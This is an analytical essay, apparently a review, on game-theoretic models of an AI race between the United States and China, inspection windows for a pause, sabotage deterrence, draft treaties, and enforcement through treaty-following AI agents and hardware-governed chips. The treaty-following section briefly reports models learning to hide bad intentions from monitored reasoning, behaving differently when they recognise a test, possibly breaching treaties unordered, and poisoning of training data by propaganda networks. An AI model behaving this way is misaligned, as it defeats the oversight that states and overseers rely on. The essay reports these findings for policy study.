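A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 here, and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the gain is smaller, the race is a coordination game and both may hold back. The gain depends on how much better it is to be first. If the loser could soon copy most of the winner's success, so that B were 8, the gain would fall to 0.4, and even a danger of c = 1 would make restraint possible.

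But however great the danger, restraint isn't certain. Once one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does, so the other gains 1.6 by accelerating too. This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added a loss of more than 1.6 to each country, a country would hold back even when its rival accelerated.

### When AGI ends the game

Governments can change course during development, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI has a probability p of not arriving, and the countries benefit from lesser AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is far off and cautious development brings greater interim benefits than racing would.

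The threat of a race can help deter cheating even without these earnings. Suppose that c = 1 and that both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that cheats has a better chance of winning than its rival only if AGI arrives in that round, because the rival accelerates from the next round on. Cheating therefore adds 1.6(1 − p) to the country's payoff and subtracts 1, so it is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving in the current round.

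Nobody can punish a country for cheating in the round when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues keep p constant, so the countries never know that they have reached the last round. If they could see that AGI was almost certain to arrive in a particular year, neither would hold back that year. Neither would then have a reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the start, as with fishing villages that know which season is their last. With c = 2, the agreement wouldn't collapse this way, because each country does better by holding back if the other does, even in the last round.

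### Four outcomes, depending on what states believe

The RAND model treats the countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May, allows one state to be ahead of the other. The states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk but slows its progress.

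Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Let K be the harm from losing control of superintelligence, on the same scale. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

K ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is its chance of losing when both choose the same policy and σ measures technological uncertainty. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, evenly matched states will pause together if K is at least 1.6. Each would pause while its rival raced only if K were at least 8.9. These thresholds, and similar ones for unequal states, produce four possible outcomes.

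| Harm from losing control (K) | Evenly matched states | One state has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (either both pause or both race), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). In Subversion, the leader prefers the safety of pausing because it still has a good chance of winning, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W were 0.7, evenly matched states could pause together at a K of 0.8.

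Roussel and colleagues argue that what governments believe K to be matters most, and they think these beliefs are moving towards a pause. They cite open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which twenty-eight countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not that either government has passed the threshold for pausing. The only evidence they cite of Chinese leaders' views is China's signature on the declaration. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

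States might also pause because they come to expect less from winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which T, C, R and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. They lower R to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower T to 3 because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. A lead of one or two generations of AI might not be enough to overcome nuclear weapons or large armies. Rivals could also shorten the lead by stealing models, and AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced states from doing this. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing against a cautious rival, but it still does better by racing if its rival races.

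Their numbers only rank the outcomes, and the ranking could change if AI improved itself so quickly that a small lead became a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

### How much inspection a pause needs

Even if both countries wanted a pause, each would need to discover a breach while it could still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second paper on AI races, calculates how long this would remain possible. In its scenario, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumed development, it would take twelve months to catch up with the halted leader, rather than six. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress would come from learning what the leader had already discovered, and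 its progress would slow as it had less left to learn.

Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out unopposed and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

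| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pause needs inspectors. If they discover a breach within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme, because it prefers a race (a payoff of 1.0) to waiting (0.6). The country that cheated then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so a country complies if it thinks it has at least a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time.

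If inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of m per month, the probability that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this probability to reach 32 per cent, m × w must be at least 0.383. With a window of twelve months, m has to be about 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach. They can be this slow because a country gains only 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

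Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m. Without that reduction, pausing together would give each country 1.5 more than racing, so the participation condition limits m to at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The compliance condition sets the minimum m needed to deter a breach, which is 0.383 divided by the window in months. At the maximum m, the shortest window in which inspections still deter a breach is 0.383 / (1.5 / 27), or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the actual window is shorter, the inspections needed for deterrence would reduce each country's payoff by more than the pause adds, so the countries would rather race.

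### Why time runs out

The follower's window starts at twelve months, but it shrinks even if both countries comply fully. They stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. After two years, each has sixteen times as much. He also assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a country that broke out then could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. The follower also learns from the leader, and that learning wouldn't speed up in the same way, so the follower's catch-up time falls by only about half.

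| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Inspection needed, per country | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the countries would still prefer the pause to a race in month 18 but not in month 24. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9. By then neither country has cheated and the gap between their AI is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only this gap would see no warning.

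The date depends mostly on how fast computing power grows and how much inspection costs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
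| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The agreement can require both countries to do the same safety research and have inspectors check this too. In Gan's simulation, this makes a three-year pause 32 per cent less risky. To illustrate, he applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk he chose for his example, which leaves 6.8 per cent. The value of pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so the countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspection. The critical window falls to 5.44 months.

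If inspection costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation doesn't fail then. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so a country that began cheating at month 31.8 wouldn't have time to catch up before the other country restarted anyway. If inspection costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower needs to catch up even on the first day of the pause.

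Equal rivals are harder to restrain. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would rely on its own research rather than on what it could learn from the leader. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the country that cheated ahead, so a pause could begin only if a small lead didn't matter. The pause could hold until month 12.4 if a country needed a twelve-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it could never start if six months were enough.

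Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could limit it. If both countries stopped adding chips, a secret programme launched in the second year would be no faster than one launched in the first. But the countries would also give up the other uses of the additional chips, which would make a pause less attractive to join.

### What the dates leave out

Gan describes his numbers as illustrative. His calculation shows which quantities affect the result and in which direction, but month 18.9 isn't a forecast, because he had no evidence for estimating how much the United States or China values survival or strategic control.

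Deterrence in this model also provides little protection if a country cheats anyway. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breach, it has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. On the first day, a breach would succeed about half the time even if each country spent its entire gain from the pause on inspection. To hold this chance to 10 per cent, a government would need six times as much inspection as deterrence requires, and would spend 5.2 on a pause that gains it 1.5. Governments usually want to know whether a rival could surprise them, and may not be satisfied with knowing that a surprise wouldn't be in the rival's interest.

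The model also depends on what counts as losing the race. Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the frozen leader. But in his simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI better than the best human experts. The follower therefore has a reason to break out only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use its better AI for military purposes in the meantime.

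A more dangerous race can make a pause harder to enforce, although in the RAND model and in Roussel and colleagues' model it makes a pause easier to agree. Gan's example uses fairly mild risks, but the scenario behind it puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent with a three-year pause. If governments believed those figures, a leading country that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably destroy both countries. The follower would know this, so no amount of inspection would deter it from cheating. By month 6.1, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the leading country's threat to race to be believable, and the pause could then hold until month 10.4.

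In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, each country's threat to race if the other cheats is believable from the start. But the pause is worth so little that, at the same cost of inspection, the countries would abandon it almost immediately. An agreement therefore works only if the danger is large enough to justify the inspections but small enough that each country would still race if the other cheated.

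It is also uncertain how much safer a pause would make the world. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can then end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance falls only from 99 to 79 per cent.

Even when the pause can hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to cheat from the first day, both will cheat, even with inspectors already at work.

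### Two plans for a pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

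Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would allow much more development before a pause. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Frontier development, once AI matches top human experts |
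| How long it lasts | Until researchers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades | Five years |
| What each state gets | Less risk of extinction, continued use of existing AI and a veto | Less risk from a race, expert-level AI and a date for restarting |
| How others notice a breach | Chip inspections, intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers | Declared chips, audited data centres and open research |
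| What a cheat could expect | Sanctions, and eventually disruption of its project | Its rival restarts, if Gan's model applies |

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on governments sharing their view of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence will kill its own people gains nothing by building it first, so it has little reason to cheat. The draft's verification rules also let the United States and China monitor each other with satellites and spies, and bar both from interfering with these methods, so the agreement doesn't depend on trust.

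An executive council, initially made up of the two countries, would run the agreement. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions, so neither would have to accept a rule that suited only the other. This veto makes the treaty easier to join but may make it harder to enforce. The council approves special inspections of suspicious sites, and the article that establishes the council requires consensus for any active decision. On that wording, a country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Refusing would look suspicious, but the other country would have to decide how to respond without proof of a violation.

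Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. The draft agreement therefore reserves for its members the AI chips and chip manufacturing that could lead to superintelligence, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

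The draft's least popular provision may be its ban on research into better AI methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but think it necessary because researchers keep finding ways to train the same AI with less computing power. The amount required has been falling by two-thirds each year. If this continued for five years, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today, and inspectors would have to look for dangerous projects in ordinary offices. This time pressure is separate from the one Gan describes, which comes from countries acquiring more chips.

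A ban on research is also harder to verify than a ban on large data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of these researchers and track where they work. But the draft's commentary concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on an entirely new approach to AI.

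Plan A requires less of each government. It has a fixed end, which reduces what a country can gain by cheating in the last months. Its open research would make secret progress easier to notice, although it could also help the follower catch up. But its five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, which also stops AI development at an earlier stage. Gan writes that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared safety work will determine whether Plan A's pause can last.

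The two plans also differ on when to stop. MIRI's team wants to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By 2035, Plan A would have produced AI capable of doing much of the research that leads to superintelligence, so its pause could come too late for inspectors to enforce. But governments that have seen such AI at work may find the danger easier to believe in, and before then they might not want the agreement MIRI drafted.

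### Sabotage as a punishment

In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is a race, but a country could also attack its rival's project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that states should deter one another in this way, and called the arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect others to stop it, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. MIRI's draft likewise allows members to disrupt a project if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

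Less inspection is needed to deter cheating when the punishment is harsher. If sabotage left a cheat with nothing, instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race, a 22 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. The critical window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and the pause could last well into its third year. Sabotage would also help with the most dangerous races, because a leader unwilling to restart its own programme might still be willing to stop its rival's.

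This assumes that the victim would carry out the attack and that the cheat wouldn't retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that states could count on either. Cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between countries that are good at them. A large AI project would be well guarded and might use its own AI to find and repair its weaknesses. If hackers and saboteurs couldn't get in, the victim would have to use missiles and risk nuclear war over what it believed was happening inside a building.

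A government that attacks a rival's data centre could be wrong about what the building is used for. Governments that fear sabotage have reason to hide their projects, and a government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other would attack and to believe that it would carry out the attack. A written agreement could help by defining what counts as a breach, which would make an attack on a legal data centre less likely.

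Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could at best delay superintelligence, because developers will need fewer large data centres as chips and methods improve, which will leave saboteurs fewer obvious targets. They prefer cooperation where possible, but think deterrence is worth further study, mainly for an emergency in which a rival seems close to a decisive advantage.

### What inspectors might give away

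The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that provides it. An inspector who confirms that a data centre complies with the agreement also learns where it is, how it is guarded and perhaps what the military uses it for. A country that relied on bombing or hacking its rival's projects would find this information very useful for planning attacks.

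Gan mentions this problem but leaves it out of his model, which includes only the resources that countries spend on monitoring. Suppose that letting in inspectors also made each country less secure, a loss equal to 0.3. Each could then spend at most 1.2 on inspection instead of 1.5. The critical window would rise to 8.6 months, and the last month in which the pause could hold would fall from 18.9 to about 12. If the loss were 0.7, the pause could never begin.

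Threats of sabotage and inspections, the two ways of strengthening an agreement, are therefore hard to combine. Sabotage is a more effective threat when states know where each other's important data centres are, but the threat makes them less willing to reveal the locations. Inspections are safer between states that don't plan to attack each other, but those states can only threaten to respond to a violation by racing to develop AI.

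Inspections would reveal fewer secrets if inspectors collected less information. They might need to know only whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues hope that devices built into the chips could eventually report this, but until then they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. Their draft includes a promise to protect commercial and state secrets, which is of limited use when the secrets would go to the country they were being kept from.

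### The two governments

A pause was only a proposal when Gan published his paper in November 2026. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, but neither it nor anything since has committed them to slow down. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They suggested starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and building confidence, and adding restrictions as governments became more concerned.

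American policy has been to win the AI race. The government's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and President Trump rejected a slowdown in similar terms in September 2026. China's intentions are harder to judge. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found in 2025 that neither public statements nor known investments showed that China was racing towards AGI. But the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

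Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if China wasn't racing, the United States could have started a race because it feared a Chinese lead. This fits the RAND model, in which a country accelerates whenever it expects its rival to. Chinese companies could also be aiming for the same technology without any decision by their government. In that case, China would have to restrain them before it could promise anything to the United States.

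Sceptics of a pause often argue that it would help China. Roussel and colleagues report that a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against pausing alone, because in the models a country that holds back while its rival races usually gets the worst payoff. It's weaker against an agreement that binds both countries.

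The doubts about whether an agreement would bind both countries are more serious. In Gan's model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, but real ones might, and a mistaken accusation could restart the race. The countries in the model also face one decision at a time. If they could foresee that the pause would no longer be worth keeping in month 19, each would have a reason to prepare for the race that followed, and the other might struggle to tell those preparations from cheating.

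The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker with clear goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders face a presidential election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term interest. An agreement signed in 2029 to pause between 2035 and 2040 would depend on presidents elected after it was signed, whom the signing president could not bind.

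## Treaties built into AI systems and chips

Researchers have proposed building an agreement's terms into AI systems and chips, so that compliance would depend less on what each government later wants. A later president, for example, might inherit systems and chips that won't do what a pause agreement forbids, and replacing them would take time.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* concerns AI agents that governments may use for espionage, logistics and military planning. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would identify the parts of the treaty its plan might violate, interpret them and estimate the chance of a breach. If the chance was higher than the treaty allowed, it would refuse and could suggest another way to reach the goal.

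Agents without this constraint could make treaties less credible. An official ordered to violate a treaty may object, leak the order or worry about prosecution, but an AI agent has no career or freedom to lose. Experiments have found that machines comply with requests to cheat much more often than people do. An agent might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help its government, and other states couldn't easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation. In Greif's account of constitutions, officials restrain a ruler because he needs them to carry out his orders. Obedient AI agents would remove that restraint, unless they were built to follow a treaty, which would restore it for whatever the treaty covers.

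The proposal would make the treaty's text a fixed limit on what such an agent may do, much as AI companies already train models to follow a written set of principles. An agent that complied only out of fear of sanctions would break the treaty whenever the benefits of a breach outweighed the likely penalties.

*Treaty-Following AI* concedes that today's AI agents are too unreliable to be trusted to follow treaties. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. Judges gave the briefs average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weak. It is also hard to know how a model reached its conclusion. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested models on unwritten international law, the models correctly described the method for identifying its rules, which relies on what states do and what they believe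 the law requires of them. But the models didn't follow that method, and drew on unsuitable sources such as reports by nonprofits. Training can make the problem worse. When researchers penalised models for revealing bad intentions in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide those intentions.

States could ignore the agents' reasoning and test the agents until every party accepted their decisions. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a skilled enough agent might justify a breach so well that no human lawyer could find the flaw. Governments also may not want neutral agents, because if a treaty has several defensible readings, each government would prefer an agent that chooses the reading that suits that government.

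A state could also try to mislead its rival's agents by filling the internet with false accounts of how the parties have applied a treaty, which international law allows interpreters to consider. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Restricting agents to authenticated records would reduce this danger.

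### Showing a rival what the agents will do

A government's promise to use treaty-following agents means little if other states can't check it. Inspectors might compare a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of a version all parties had approved. They could examine its training data for tampering, or measure a data centre's electricity use to see whether agents were doing more computation than their written reasoning accounted for. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audited a random sample of their legal judgements.

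These checks would cover only the agents a state admitted to having. It could run others in a hidden data centre, or through a private company it claimed not to control. Developers also replace their models often, and the replacements would have to follow the treaty too. Treaty-following agents could help build their successors, but they would need extensive access to a government's AI projects, and that access would be dangerous if their training had failed.

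How soon anyone noticed a breach would depend on what the treaty required. A state would quickly notice if another state's agents stopped sending the money or technology they owed it. A cyberattack would be harder to trace, and a government that secretly used agents to automate AI research on its own networks might go undetected for much longer.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The agreement could instead operate through the chips that run AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. In a verification agreement, this processor would only report on the chip's use, for example by proving that nobody had trained a forbidden model on it. In a ruleset agreement, it would also block forbidden uses.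 For example, it might block training that used more than a certain amount of computing power unless the model passed safety checks.

Rival states would first have to trust the devices. If they couldn't agree on a design, two blocs could each supply one of a device's two processors, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. Neither bloc could then exploit a secret flaw in its own processor. Each bloc would check the other, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards.

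Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 and could always recognise an altered one, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching somebody who had altered 1,000 devices. But a single altered device would almost certainly go undetected, and that could be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie therefore want other safeguards, including continuous oversight of factories and random allocation of devices to customers.

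The rules would need frequent updates as AI changed. In the simplest design, all the major states would have to sign each update with a cryptographic key, and each update would expire after perhaps three months. If any state refused to sign, the chips would lock when the last update expired, so each state could threaten to disable everyone's chips. Allowing a majority to extend the existing rules would weaken this threat. But if one state could extend them alone, it might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its chips on the old ones.

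### Which agreement gives a cheat the smaller lead?

Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds of agreement with a model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth v. If either state cheats, both race, with a probability d of catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the state that cheated first wins if they avoid catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0, so a state complies if

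v × (1 − d) × q < 1.

| Value of winning (v) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Cheating pays if the first cheat's chance of winning (q) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If d is above 1 − 1/v, even a state that is sure to win does better by not cheating. With v at 1.5, the chance of catastrophe must be above one in three. Aarne and Petrie give the cutoff as 1/v, which follows from their formula only when v is 2. They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, which can make cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5, the 74 per cent in the second row would fall to 61.

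Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report forbidden uses would probably deter cheating better than chips that block them. Under a verification agreement, a state that discovers a breach can immediately use its own chips without restriction. Under a ruleset agreement, the cheat may have spent years finding a way around the restrictions, while its rival's chips still obey them. Suppose this gives the cheat an 80 per cent chance of winning, compared with 60 per cent under verification. With v at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, cheating is worth 1.08 under the ruleset and 0.81 under verification, so only the ruleset agreement fails. The cheat could also refuse to sign an update that would free its rival's chips.

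A ruleset makes it harder to cheat successfully. But a government that can secretly look for a flaw with little effort has a reason to do so even when it will probably fail, because it can keep complying if it finds nothing.

Rulesets would be more stable than a verification agreement if a few hours of unrestricted computing could give a cheating state a decisive advantage. Its rival would learn of the breach too late to respond, so only chips that blocked the breach would help. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't find this scenario especially plausible. They also point out that a verification agreement could collapse very suddenly, since both states would have many unrestricted chips ready for dangerous work. Governments that understood this danger beforehand would have another reason not to cheat.

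In the same model, a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race would refuse to join if the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, because racing would be worth 1.08 and joining only 1. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96 and the state would join. At 10 per cent, its rival could still persuade it to join by offering a concession worth slightly more than 0.08. The rival would expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could offer much more and still gain. But a state that feared being bound by its own chips while its rival evaded the rules might reject any ruleset agreement.

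### Institutions that might last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider a much more powerful form of automatic enforcement. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that an institution run by such AI could keep enforcing its founders' rules for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they make few claims about how likely this is.

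The institution would first need to preserve the meaning of its rules. Written laws leave gaps because their drafters can't foresee every case, but an AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could apply them to new cases. Keeping copies in many places would guard against damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, a majority will be corrupt about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001 per cent. Copying can't correct a misunderstanding in the original, because every copy will repeat it.

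The AI would also have to keep pursuing the same goals while it learned. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state and bring back copies of the original to decide difficult cases. At the extreme, it could ban philosophical arguments or new technology that might change the systems' values. In Greif and Laitin's terms, it would be trying to stop its quasi-parameters from changing. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this part, since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal.

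Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power. AI would do all its essential work, so it wouldn't depend on soldiers who might join a coup, and it could assign an AI to watch every person. Its leaders' deaths needn't threaten it either, although this may be a small change. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age.

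AI guards would be one answer to Juvenal's question of who guards the guards, if they really had no ambitions of their own. Rival states don't begin with a dominant institution, but Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they might jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Each state would have to prefer this to keeping its own weapons, and trust the design before handing over power it might never recover.

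### Who keeps the systems installed?

Until AI systems are stronger than the states that built them, governments can replace them. A government can train agents that ignore the treaty, or gradually leave a ruleset agreement by making chips without restrictions. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open how states could withdraw. According to the paper, a state whose agents broke the treaty would risk retaliation or the treaty's collapse, which are the usual penalties in a self-enforcing agreement.

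Technology can still change how long it takes to leave a treaty and whether others notice. Suppose the two fishing villages put locks on their boats that prevent overfishing, and removing the locks takes a season. If one village starts removing its locks in full view, its neighbour does the same during that season. Both start overfishing the next season, so neither ever earns 5 by cheating alone. Neither village therefore has a reason to remove its locks, however impatient it is.

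Now suppose one village secretly removes its locks. Its neighbour discovers this after a season of overfishing, but needs three more seasons to remove its own locks. The cheat can therefore overfish alone for four seasons, so a village will comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.84, compared with 0.5 without any locks. Locks are thus worse than no locks if a cheat can remove its own in secret and the victim can't remove its own quickly.

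Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing chip production among countries so that none can make advanced chips alone, as was already the case when they wrote. This would slow a state's exit from an agreement and give the other members time to respond, but each government would have to prefer depending on its rivals to building its own factories.

### When the rule is wrong

An agreement that is hard to change also preserves its authors' mistakes and injustices. American slaveholders would have welcomed a way to keep enforcing the bargain over slavery after the North had outgrown the South.

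Protection against one danger can increase another. If all the major states must approve new rules for chips, none can easily use the rules against the others, but the state most willing to take risks decides how strict they are. Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet that only lets rules become looser, which would protect users from future restrictions but prevent governments from tightening them in response to a newly discovered danger. A panel of human judges could revise how treaty-following agents interpret the treaty, but states might withdraw if the panel departed too far from what they had agreed.

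Automatic enforcement could also entrench a ruler. A dictator with loyal AI soldiers wouldn't have to worry about the army refusing orders. A government that could switch off particular chips might use this power against its critics. Aarne and Petrie propose that approval from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running, and that small amounts of computing should always remain available. These protections would help someone with friends in another government more than someone all the governments wanted to silence.

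Finnveden and colleagues point out that democracy and basic rights might also need lasting protection. They suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as votes. But an institution could also become permanent without anyone choosing this, by first securing itself for a few decades and then gradually extending its life.

Rules that expire make this less likely, because governments have to renew their consent. They also give each government a regular chance to stop cooperating, so they lose some of the durability that made automatic enforcement attractive. That seems worthwhile for a first agreement about a technology that changes within months. Chips that only report would also be a safer start than chips that enforce rules, because a state could respond at once to a breach, and governments could abandon a bad rule without first having to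 override their own chips.
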